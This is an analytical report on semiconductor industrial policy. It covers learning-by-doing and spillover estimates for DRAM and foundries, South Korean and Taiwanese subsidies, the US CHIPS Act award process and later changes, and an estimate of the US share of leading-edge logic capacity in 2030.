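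Samsung began selling 64K DRAMs in 1984, a year before memory prices collapsed. Unlike most American DRAM makers, Samsung and South Korea's other conglomerates kept investing despite their losses. When prices recovered in 1987 and 1988, they had fabs ready, and the 1986 US–Japan trade agreement was holding back their Japanese rivals. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimates that the agreement had roughly the same effect as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese producers' costs for 64K and 256K chips.

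The share of the losses that the South Korean government covered is hard to estimate because a conglomerate can spend a cheap loan on any of its businesses. Still, the credit probably mattered more than the research money during the slump, since a company without cash could not have built the next fab, however good its technology.

### Learning by doing

Governments often justify paying companies to make chips at a loss by pointing to learning by doing, which means that the cost of each chip falls as a producer's total output to date rises. When a company starts making a new chip, as much as 90 per cent of its output may be faulty. With experience, the engineers can get that below 10 per cent. The usual formula is:

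cost per chip = c × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative output, c is the cost when Q equals 1, and b measures how fast the producer learns. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the "learning rate". A learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

Suppose a chip costs $10 to make once a company has produced a million of them. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the cost falls to $8 at two million, $6.40 at four million and $5.12 at eight million. If the company then charges $5.12, a newcomer on the same curve loses money on every chip until it has made eight million. Between its first million and its eighth, it loses about $10 million. In practice it would lose more, because the established company's costs would keep falling with experience and it could cut its price again.

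These losses do not in themselves justify a subsidy, because private investors should be willing to cover them if the newcomer will eventually earn the money back. The argument for public money is stronger if some of the learning spills over to other companies, because then no company gets the full benefit of its own production and each produces too little.

Irwin and Klenow looked for such spillovers in quarterly sales by 32 companies, covering seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. They defined a company's experience as:

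experience = own output + α × output of other companies in the same country + γ × output of companies abroad

The learning rate averaged 20 per cent, α averaged 0.28 and γ 0.32. A company therefore learned more than three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it mattered little whether the rival was at home or abroad. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so a company still learned more in total from its rivals' output than from its own. On these estimates, a government that subsidises its own chipmakers also reduces costs for their foreign competitors.

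Experience with one generation of chips helped appreciably with the next in only two of seven cases, which is consistent with Samsung's entry into the market. Seven companies started making DRAMs with the 64K generation without having made the 16K chip, and five others dropped out. Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived, since each generation lasted only three to five years. Yet South Korean companies have led in memory for about three decades. Something else must have sustained their lead, and their ability to pay for new fabs during a slump seems a likely explanation.

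The 20 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. When they allowed costs to change steadily over time for reasons other than learning, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the rate for the one-megabit chip fell from 18 per cent to 1 per cent and the rate for the four-megabit chip rose from 19 to 32 per cent. A later study of DRAMs, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products.

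### Measuring subsidies and spillovers since 2004

Goldberg and colleagues studied foundries and tried to measure government spending. They did historical research and used software to search policy descriptions in Global Trade Alert, a database of measures that affect foreign businesses. After checking the results by hand, they had 58 chip policies in 17 countries from 2010 to 2022, and they put a dollar value on as many as they could. Chinese provinces rarely publish totals, so the researchers used a market research firm's estimates without knowing how the firm had made them.

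They conclude that China's support is not unusually large for the size of its economy. South Korea's support came to $51 for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, and China's to $42. However, South Korea's figure would be under $5 without a single package from 2021, which they value at $72 billion. They also count announced sums instead of money paid out, and the full value of loans instead of what borrowers save in interest. The comparison with China therefore seems weak.

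The database search found no chip policies in Taiwan, although an OECD study based on company accounts for 2014–18 had identified Taiwan as a major supporter of its chipmakers. The database records only new measures, so it would miss long-standing tax breaks.

Goldberg and colleagues also estimated subsidies from the prices that fabless companies reported paying foundries in 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019. They inferred production costs from these prices, adjusted for wages, chip complexity, technology and each foundry's experience, and treated any remaining difference between countries as a subsidy. The adjusted costs were 6 to 7 per cent lower than Taiwan's in Japan, South Korea, China and Singapore, and 4 to 5 per cent lower in Europe and the United States. Cheap electricity or better management could produce the same differences, so these estimates are at best a rough guide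 to subsidies.

Their estimate of the learning rate depends on which kinds of learning they include:

| Sources of learning included | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

With all three included, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign wafer of the same technology. Again, total foreign output is often large enough to outweigh this difference. The foundry also learns almost a fifth as much from a wafer it makes in a different technology as from one it makes in the same technology. This benefit across technologies may help explain why TSMC's lead has lasted. Irwin and Klenow mostly did not find it in memory chips.

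The evidence for cross-border spillovers comes from the prices latecomers charged. Foundries in Taiwan and Japan first sold 90 nm wafers at high prices, then cut those prices quickly, while Chinese foundries entered later at lower prices. Goldberg and colleagues infer that the latecomers had learned from the leaders, perhaps through shared customers and equipment suppliers. But government subsidies in a foundry's first years would produce the same pattern, and Goldberg and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for China. They reply that latecomers in other countries also started with low prices, but by their own estimates those countries subsidised production too.

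The estimated learning rate has also changed a lot between versions of the work. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, an October 2025 talk by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, gave an estimate of 44 per cent, with a confidence interval from 21 to 60 per cent, but the estimate four months later was half that.

The model leaves out research subsidies and memory chips, the product on which South Korea built its industry, and it treats each country as having a single foundry company. As of the August 2026 version, Goldberg and colleagues had yet to simulate what would have happened without subsidies, or what happens when several countries subsidise at once, and they list both as future work. The study therefore can't yet show whether the subsidies were worth their cost.

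### Whether other countries could repeat it

Taiwan and South Korea are famous examples because they succeeded where similar programmes elsewhere did not. Inmos, a chipmaker the British government set up in 1978, appears in Irwin and Klenow's data for only two generations of DRAM. China has tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s, often with the same policies as its neighbours, but has had less access to foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial technology from abroad. Taiwan and South Korea had both the technology and the subsidies, so their history can't show how much the subsidies achieved alone.

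Taiwan's planners also had failures. In 1982, on the advice of a panel that included foreign experts, the government made biotechnology a priority. Thirty years later, the National Academies doubted that the modest results justified the investment. ITRI's venture capital arm funds some of the institute's spin-offs, and about three in ten of those succeed. Even in the foundry industry, TSMC's competitors had together lost money by about 2005, according to an analyst who calculated that TSMC had earned 110 per cent of the industry's total profit to date.

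The successes also took a long time. South Korea became the world leader in DRAMs about 15 years after its 1977 plan. TSMC overtook Intel in manufacturing technology only around 2018, more than four decades after ITRI bought RCA's process. A government that pays TSMC to build a fab in its country can skip much of that wait, but it gets a branch of a foreign company rather than a leading chipmaker of its own.

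Both countries also depended on foreign customers. American computer makers needed memory chips when Japanese supply was short, and American fabless companies needed someone to manufacture the chips they designed. TSMC could win orders from fabless companies when almost no other company specialised in making chips for others, whereas a new foundry today would have to take those orders from TSMC.

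## The US CHIPS Act: the 20 per cent target and the awards

Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the United States pays leading chipmakers, including foreign ones, to build plants in the country. Congress provided $39 billion for this and another $11 billion for research, and created a tax credit for chip plants. The best-known target is for the United States to produce 20 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from zero in 2022.

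### Where the 20 per cent figure came from

American officials usually begin with a different figure, the country's share of world capacity for all chips, which fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022, according to a report by Boston Consulting Group and the SIA. American capacity still rose over those 32 years if world capacity grew more than 3.7-fold, but the GAO takes the figures as evidence that it declined. The gap was clearer at the leading edge, since in 2022 the United States made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale, and only 3 per cent of the two main types of memory chip.

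When the Commerce Department invited applications in February 2023, NIST listed its objectives for the end of the decade. For leading-edge logic, it wanted at least two new clusters, each with several large fabs close together, nearby suppliers and a skilled workforce. Each cluster also had to be attractive enough for companies to keep expanding there without further grants. None of NIST's objectives was a percentage, and the department's formal performance goal, *Advance U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*, is also for two clusters.

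Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, gave the 20 per cent figure a year later, in a speech on 26 February 2024 at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the prepared text, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she says "we anticipate" that the investments will put the country on track for roughly 20 per cent by 2030. In the transcript, CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024), the moderator says that she has named the figure for the first time. Raimondo explains that she had not known what was possible a year earlier, before the applications arrived.

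The 20 per cent figure began as a forecast, which Commerce based on companies' plans. No law sets a target for market share. The CHIPS Act gives priority to projects that fill gaps in the domestic supply chain or secure supplies for national security, and it reserves at least $2 billion for older chips. A company that falls behind can lose grant money, but there is no penalty if the national share falls short of 20 per cent.

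The forecast covers only logic chips, and the programme uses an EUV test to define which of them are leading-edge. Raimondo spoke of the share of chips the country would produce, while the GAO describes the forecast as a share of manufacturing. Neither specifies whether the share is measured in chips, wafers or dollars. The 20 per cent figure also can't be compared with the fall in the US share from 37 to 10 per cent, which covers chips of every kind. The United States could reach 20 per cent in leading-edge logic and still have about a tenth of total chip capacity.

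Raimondo said in the same speech that Commerce would favour projects due to operate by 2030 and turn down good ones that would open later. That was a reasonable way to get results sooner, but it also means that officials chose projects partly to help meet the 2030 forecast.

### How an award worked

Companies first submitted a short statement of interest and then an application. Commerce received more than 600 statements. It planned to spend about $28 billion on leading-edge plants, but companies asked for more than $70 billion to build them. According to the GAO, the department chose 40 projects from 103 applications.

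If officials liked an application, they signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, which bound neither side. They then checked the company's finances, customers, construction plans and security risks, and negotiated a final contract. The first preliminary memorandum came in December 2023 and the first final award in September 2024, two years after the Act passed. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 12 companies that had signed a preliminary memorandum more than a year earlier but had no final award on public record. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, appear in the GAO's list of final awards the following month.

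To set the size of a grant, officials estimated how profitable the project would be without it. They then calculated the grant needed to reach the minimum profit at which the company would invest, after counting the tax credit and any state or local aid. Grants were generally meant to cover 5 to 15 per cent of a project's capital cost. Grants above $3 billion for one project needed extra approval.

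This method gives companies a reason to understate their expected profits. To encourage more honest forecasts, Commerce used a profit-sharing clause, which was normally compulsory for grants above $150 million and covered 27 of the 40 projects. If profits pass an agreed threshold, the company pays the government a share of the excess. The median threshold was $7.7 billion and the median share was 22 per cent, so a project that earned $1 billion above the threshold would pay back about $220 million. Commerce set the thresholds well above projected profits and did not expect to collect.

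The company pays for the work first, and Commerce reimburses it after proof that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of wafers. As the GAO explains, a contract can attach three kinds of date to this work:

- **Anticipated completion date:** the company loses nothing by missing it.
- **Due date:** the company must reach the milestone by then to receive the payment.
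- **Clawback date:** if the whole project is unfinished by then, the government may demand back what it has paid.

Recipients also accept limits on expanding in China.

### Who received the money

The GAO reported in December 2025 that, by the end of July that year, 19 companies had received awards totalling $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans.

| Company | Projects | Grants | Loans |
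|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 6 | $7.9bn | none |
| TSMC | 3 | $6.6bn | $5.0bn |
| Micron | 5 | $6.4bn | none |
| Samsung | 4 | $4.7bn | none |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | $1.6bn | none |
| GlobalFoundries | 3 | $1.6bn | none |
| 13 others | 16 | $2.1bn | $0.5bn |
| **Total** | **40** | **$30.9bn** | **$5.5bn** |

The grants covered between 4.6 and 38.8 per cent of a project's expected capital cost, with a median of 14.2 per cent. For most recipients, the tax credit, then 25 per cent, was worth more than the grant.

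Leading-edge logic accounts for 15 of the 40 projects, or nearly 40 per cent, but for about 59 per cent of the grant money, by the Congressional Research Service's calculation. The project count gives a $32 million glass plant the same weight as a fab with a grant of over $2 billion. As a rough check on the 59 per cent, grants for TSMC's three Arizona fabs, Samsung's two new fabs in Taylor, Texas, and Intel's sites other than its packaging plant in New Mexico total about $18 billion of the $30.7 billion awarded by January 2025, which is the same share. Neither the project count nor the grant share includes the loans.

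Packaging received much less. *Innovation Lightbulb*, by Borges, Deng and Heng, puts the share that went to specialist packaging and testing companies at 3 per cent, although some chipmakers also spend part of their grants on packaging.

By July 2025, companies had reported reaching 24 of the 161 milestones. Commerce had paid out $6 billion and was still checking many of the reports. The last milestone is due in October 2033, so a low count at that stage is unsurprising.

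The GAO's update of August 2026 raises the totals to 24 companies, 49 projects and $31.7 billion in grants. None of the nine new projects makes leading-edge logic. Most produce metals or magnets, and two make or package power chips. The update again reports 24 completed milestones, with 125 in progress, but this count differs from the earlier one because it excludes Intel and includes only milestones for which Commerce has paid. Of the 24, companies completed all those with due dates on time, and about half by the anticipated date. Nine unfinished milestones had passed their anticipated dates by April 2026.

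Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by then, or 42 per cent of the grants awarded. Intel received $7.9 billion of that under special terms, which makes the programme look further along than it is. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22 per cent.

### New terms from 2025

Howard Lutnick, who succeeded Raimondo, told senators in June 2025 that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more. TSMC's grant of $6.6 billion is just under 4 per cent of the $165 billion it now plans to spend in the United States. Micron's planned investment grew to $200 billion, and its grant rose by $275 million. Both percentages will hold only if the companies spend what they have announced. The Congressional Research Service found no award that the government had publicly cut or withdrawn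 by July 2026.

Congress raised the tax credit from 25 to 35 per cent. Under the old terms, a project with the median grant could recover 14.2 per cent of its cost from the grant and up to 25 per cent from the credit, for a total of 39.2 per cent. With a 4 per cent grant and the new credit, the maximum is 39 per cent. The government can therefore claim a much better deal on grants, although taxpayers still cover almost the same share of the cost.

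The deadline did not change when the rate rose. Companies can claim the credit only for plants on which they start construction by 31 December 2026, though they may finish them years later. Congress had not extended the deadline by 27 November, according to 박 (2026), *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host Samsung's and TSMC's plants, had introduced a bill on 19 November to extend it by five years. The leaders of both parties on the Senate's tax-writing committee had called for an extension in August, according to Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*.

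Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argues that a tax credit guaranteed for many years attracts more plants than a higher one that soon expires, because companies need years to choose a site, obtain permits and build. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls for Congress to let the credit lapse because it has become a subsidy for data centres and the AI build-out. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79 per cent higher than a year before, so chipmakers hardly need public money to expand. The better argument for the credit is that without it they would expand outside the United States.

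Intel's terms changed the most. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to the company in return for 9.9 per cent of its shares. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate programme for military chips. The government had already promised Intel nearly all of this money in 2024, so Intel's gain was quicker payment and release from the remaining milestones on its grant. The GAO found that Commerce now treats all six Intel projects as complete because the company has spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs. One of the six projects is the Ohio fab, whose opening Intel had postponed to 2030 just six months before the deal.

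The government's stake in Intel was worth $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, a paper gain of almost $36 billion, which is more than all the grants in the programme. But the government can no longer withhold money if Intel builds late or not at all. The 20 per cent forecast was made before that change, and Intel's plants received about two-fifths of the grants for leading-edge logic.

The deal makes it harder for Intel to leave manufacturing. If Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent, the government may buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. At July's share price of $103, that would be expensive for the other shareholders.

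Commerce has since taken shares more regularly in its deals. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same amount, so the grant was in effect a share purchase. On 29 July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent, which are not yet awards, to give seven companies $874 million for research on packaging, memory, optics and materials. All seven must give the government equity in return, according to Global Trade Alert's *CHIPS Act funding for seven compute supply chain companies* (2026). GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to develop equipment that moves data by light, Kepler up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment that stacks and connects chips.

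Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes these letters as a turn away from subsidising foundries and towards other bottlenecks in AI computing. The shift makes sense, because the first awards did little for packaging. But $874 million is less than 3 per cent of what Commerce has awarded for plants, and it comes from a research budget in which the department had cancelled $7.8 billion of earlier awards, most of it for a national research centre. Commerce had also ended one of three $100 million packaging awards and stopped paying on another, whose recipient then halted work. Some of the new money therefore only replaces support that Commerce had withdrawn.

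### How much investment the Act caused

Supporters of the Act often point to announced investment. Raimondo said companies had announced almost $200 billion before Commerce awarded anything. Borges and colleagues cite an SIA total of over $540 billion, and 박 reports that the figure was above $825 billion by November 2026. These are plans, some for the 2030s, and they include plants that companies would have built anyway.

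The cost of the Act depends heavily on how many such plants there are:

public cost per extra dollar invested = subsidy as a share of project cost ÷ share of investment that would not otherwise have happened

At a subsidy of 39 per cent, each extra dollar of investment costs the public 78 cents if half of the investment is new, and $1.95 if only a fifth is.

Direct evidence on that share is scarce. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab before Congress passed the Act, and in June 2025 that fab became the first project Commerce certified as complete. The $2.9 billion award looks like payment for something TSMC was already doing, but TSMC may have started because it expected a subsidy. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, gives some support to this second reading. Bilge Erten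 and colleagues found that chip companies in the US began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill, 14 months before the CHIPS Act became law. They conclude that some chipmakers may already have been counting on subsidies when they planned new fabs.

GlobalFoundries reportedly held back its construction plans for a second fab in New York state until the Act passed, and TSMC gave uncertainty over its grant as one reason for postponing its second Arizona fab. These delays suggest that the money affected at least the timing of the projects, although a company negotiating a grant has a strong incentive to say that it can't go ahead without one. Raimondo said that companies typically settled for less than half of what they had asked for, so their first requests were a poor guide to what they needed.

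Demand for AI chips rose steeply after the Act passed. When TSMC later brought forward its Arizona schedule, an executive attributed the change to AI-related demand from customers. A simple comparison of investment before and after August 2022 would attribute the effects of the AI boom to the Act and miss any investment that companies had started early because they expected the subsidy.

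## Whether the new US plants can reach the target

The US target of producing 20 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030 depends on new fabs from TSMC in Arizona, Intel in Arizona and Ohio, and Samsung in Texas. TSMC and Intel each have a new Arizona fab making chips in volume, but most of the other capacity is still under construction or only planned.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. President Trump said at the ceremony that the company was now investing $365 billion in the state, but TSMC told Reuters the figure was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Only the first Arizona fab is making chips for sale.

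| Fab | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4 nm) | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 (3 nm) | Built, equipment going in | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 (2 nm and its successor) | Under construction | Planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 or newer | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth | A14 (1.4 nm), according to Trump | Just begun | No date |
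| Sixth | Not announced | Planned | No date |

The first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Its capacity is harder to establish because TSMC gives only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the whole site. In December 2022, however, TSMC said the first two fabs together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each.

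Apple's orders provide a rough check on the fab's capacity. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects the Arizona fab to make more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. A wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, and at a yield of 90 per cent about 575 of them work. Apple would then need about 174,000 wafers a year, or 14,500 a month. That is consistent with a fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month and has several other customers, although Apple's smaller chips would take fewer wafers.

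By January 2026, TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab and expected volume production in the second half of 2027, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By October it was installing equipment and had narrowed the date to the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of that month's call. Qualifying the production lines and increasing output can take up to a year after the equipment is installed, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). The date is therefore realistic but leaves little room for delays.

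If equipment reaches the third fab in September 2027, as planned, the same pace would give volume production in the second half of 2028, well before 2030. The fourth fab is less certain. TSMC began initial work on it in April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The first fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that speed, the fourth would start volume production in late 2029 and the fifth in mid-2030, and each would need more time to reach full capacity.

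TSMC broke ground in December, 27 days before the deadline for the 35 per cent tax credit. The ceremony probably had as much to do with the credit as with demand for chips in 2030.

The rest of the $265 billion plan has no firm timetable. Before July 2026 TSMC planned six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It then added $100 billion for what its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called "four or more" further fabs, including packaging plants, and he told analysts there was no firm schedule (TSMC). EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the eventual number of logic fabs at from six to more than 10.

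TSMC is also considering two projects in Texas, but neither belongs in a count for 2030. It has filed plans for a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, where production of chips at 2 nm or better would start in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). It is also talking to Elon Musk's Terafab, a planned chip plant, about using capacity there, and insists on running any such fab itself.

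Arizona gets each process years after Taiwan does. TSMC began making N3 chips in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Arizona. It began volume production of N2 in Taiwan in late 2025, and it plans to start A14 production in 2028. AMD already sells sixth-generation server processors and plans to make them on N2 in Arizona, but it has given no date for the Arizona versions. By 2030 the newest Arizona fabs will probably be about one generation behind the newest in Taiwan.

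### Intel and Samsung

Intel announced in October 2025 that Fab 52, its newest Arizona fab, was ready to make chips on 18A, a process Intel places in the same class as TSMC's N2. The fab's main customer is Intel, which uses 18A for laptop and server processors. Intel's finance chief said that month that yields were high enough to supply the products but too low for the profit margins the company wanted.

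The Ohio fab has no such certainty. Intel planned to open it in 2026, but in February 2025 postponed the opening to 2030. The Congressional Research Service reports that Intel repeated in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers, but was still building in June 2026. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to work with Intel on products that fit into Nvidia's AI systems. The agreement helped Intel, but it did not commit Nvidia to having its own AI processors made in Intel's fabs.

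Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and expected to start production in 2024. In December 2023 it moved the date to 2025. By April 2024, when the Commerce Department announced Samsung's preliminary award, the expected start was 2026. The fab lacked a large customer until July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract through 2033 for AI chips that Samsung is to make there. The contract is worth about $2 billion a year. At an assumed $20,000 a wafer, that would pay for about 8,600 wafers a month, well short of filling a large modern fab.

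Intel and Samsung could still win customers before 2030. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said that several American companies were talking to both. Wei replied that there were no shortcuts, and that choosing a technology, designing for it and increasing production took about five years. By that estimate, a customer that turned to Intel in 2026 would get chips in volume in 2031. But Wei has an interest in making a switch sound slow, and in January he told investors that TSMC's own customers commit "at least two to three years in advance". Those customers already know TSMC's processes, so a newcomer to Intel or Samsung would probably need longer. Some could still have chips by 2030.

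### Why the dates moved

Companies have mainly attributed their schedule changes to slow government awards, too few skilled workers, permits, and changes in demand. For logic chips, the record suggests that demand mattered most.

Samsung and TSMC both postponed fabs while waiting for their awards. Industry media reported that Samsung had urged the government to pay sooner. Samsung also had no large customer for its Taylor plant, which may have contributed to the delay. A late award cannot explain Intel's delay, because Intel postponed its Ohio project about three months after its final award. Intel said that the new date reflected its business needs and wider market demand.

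TSMC first planned to start production at its second fab in 2026, then postponed it to 2028, and has since brought it forward to 2027 because customers want AI chips. The fab will still open about a year later than TSMC originally promised, although news reports describe it as accelerated.

A lack of skilled workers caused a shorter delay. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install equipment in a chip plant. It wanted to bring in workers from Taiwan, but the local building unions objected. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement that reportedly supported a training programme and allowed some specialists from abroad. TSMC made up the lost time, and the fab was in volume production by the end of 2024.

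Labour could become a bigger problem as more fabs open at once. The SIA has projected that 67,000, or 58 per cent, of the new chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030 will go unfilled. But the SIA lobbies for training money, and its projection does not account for companies raising wages or recruiting from other industries.

Permits have mostly delayed plants that do not affect the 20 per cent figure for logic chips. Micron, for example, wants to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands for a memory fab near Syracuse, New York, so the project did not qualify for the exemption from environmental review that Congress gave many chip projects in 2024. Micron has postponed the opening from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. The county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies, and Micron said it had based the new date on how long other fabs, including TSMC's, were taking.

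### An estimate for 2030

No company publishes its capacity for every process, so any estimate of the American share must combine published figures with assumptions. This estimate counts wafer starts per month on processes that use EUV machines, following the American definition of leading-edge logic.

The first step is to estimate present capacity outside the United States. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and 69 per cent of its wafer revenue came from its 2, 3 and 5 nm processes. If wafers account for 85 per cent of all revenue and wafers from these processes sell for $20,000 each on average, TSMC sold about 1.37 million of them in the quarter, or roughly 455,000 a month. Subtracting 25,000 for Arizona leaves 430,000. Samsung's fabs in South Korea and Intel's in Ireland might add 50,000, for a total of 480,000 a month abroad. This total may be a little high,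 since it implies a smaller world share for Taiwan than the 90 per cent or more that Patel and colleagues reported.

The middle case assumes that wafer capacity abroad grows by 15 per cent a year up to 2030. In January 2026 TSMC expected its revenue to grow by almost 25 per cent a year from 2024 to 2029, but wafer capacity should grow more slowly because part of that revenue growth comes from higher prices and packaging. TSMC's plans still support an assumption of substantial growth. It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, including two new 3 nm fabs in Tainan, as well as a 3 nm fab in Japan. It also expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

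The last step is to add up the capacity of the American fabs. The estimate uses 25,000 wafer starts a month for each full TSMC fab, based on the company's 2022 figure, and a smaller number for a fab that has only just opened. The high figure for Intel in Arizona is the full capacity of Fab 52 in press reports from late 2025. The figures for Samsung and Ohio are assumptions. The estimate excludes Intel's development fabs in Oregon.

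| Thousands of wafer starts a month in 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first and second fabs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| TSMC's third fab | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| TSMC's fourth fab | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| TSMC's fifth fab | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Intel, Arizona | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Intel, Ohio | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| **United States** | **85** | **135** | **200** |
| Yearly growth abroad from 2026 | 20% | 15% | 10% |
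| **Rest of the world** | **995** | **840** | **703** |
| **American share** | **7.9%** | **13.8%** | **22.1%** |

The United States passes 20 per cent only in the high case, which needs nearly every fab to open on time and foreign capacity to grow slowly. The two are unlikely to happen together, because demand for AI chips speeds up construction in both Arizona and Taiwan.

The American share depends more on the American fabs than on growth abroad. If foreign capacity grows by 15 per cent a year, the share ranges from 9.2 per cent with the low set of fabs to 19.2 per cent with the high set. With the middle case for American fabs, lowering foreign growth from 20 to 10 per cent a year raises the share only from 11.9 to 16.1 per cent. To reach 20 per cent in the middle case, the United States would need 210,000 wafer starts a month. The shortfall of 75,000 equals three more fabs the size of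 TSMC's first.

Whether N4 still counts as leading-edge in 2030 matters surprisingly little. It will be an old process by then, and a strict definition would exclude Arizona's first fab. But that definition would also exclude the much larger number of 5 nm and 4 nm wafers that TSMC and Samsung make in Asia. If that Asian output is 150,000 wafers a month, the US share stays at 13.8 per cent in the middle case, falls to 6.6 per cent in the low case and rises to 24 per cent in the high case. A definition that started at 2 nm would make the United States much more dependent on Intel and Samsung, which supply 50,000 of the 85,000 American wafer starts at that level in the middle case.

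The estimate could be far off. If the average wafer sells for $25,000, TSMC makes a fifth fewer wafers than assumed here and the American share is higher. Changing only the starting figure to reflect that price raises the middle case to about 16.5 per cent.

### Comparison with the official and industry forecasts

Raimondo made the 20 per cent forecast in February 2024, when Intel still planned to open its Ohio fab well before 2030 and the AI boom had not yet led TSMC to expand so quickly in Taiwan. On current plans, a share of 10 to 17 per cent looks more likely. The share could be different if measured by value, because a 2 nm wafer sells for much more than a 4 nm one.

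The department's formal goal of two clusters looks easier to meet. TSMC and Intel both have leading-edge fabs in the Phoenix area, and TSMC is planning far more there than its grant pays for. The second cluster would probably have to be in central Texas, which would require Samsung to keep expanding there or TSMC to go ahead with its fab.

In May 2024 the SIA and Boston Consulting Group forecast a higher US share, 28 per cent of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nm by 2032. This category is broader than the EUV one because it includes older 7 nm processes, and the date is two years later. If capacity abroad kept growing at 15 per cent a year, it would reach about 1.1 million wafer starts a month in 2032. The United States would need about 430,000 for a 28 per cent share, more than three times the middle case for 2030. TSMC's fifth and sixth fabs and the plants in Texas and Ohio could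 not make up the difference in two years.

TSMC says about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona "after completion", but gives no date. The figure covers only TSMC and its newest processes. In the middle case, Arizona would have 35,000 wafer starts a month at 2 nm and below in 2030. That would be 30 per cent only if TSMC's worldwide total were no more than about 117,000. TSMC should pass that total well before 2030, since its N2 capacity is set to more than double in 2027. The 30 per cent is better read as a description of the finished site some time in the 2030s, and it will hold only if the number of TSMC fabs grows proportionally faster in Arizona than in Taiwan.

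### Where Arizona wafers become finished chips

All of these shares include any wafer made in a US fab, even if the chips then leave the country. Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell AI processors in October 2025, but it had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and has not said which chips it will handle or when. Amkor, an American packaging company with a $407 million award, is building another in Peoria, near Phoenix. It has changed sites and delayed the start of production from 2027 to 2028. One media report partly attributed the move to residents' fears that industrial chemicals would get through the water treatment system, while the city government attributed it to market demand and a bigger project. SK Hynix plans to open a plant in Indiana for stacking HBM, also in 2028.

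Until then, Intel has the main advanced packaging capacity in the United States, in New Mexico. Its EMIB-T method, which joins chips through small silicon bridges, competes with CoWoS. Wei said in July 2026 that he welcomed the competition because TSMC's own packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, so it would benefit if Intel packaged some of the processors.

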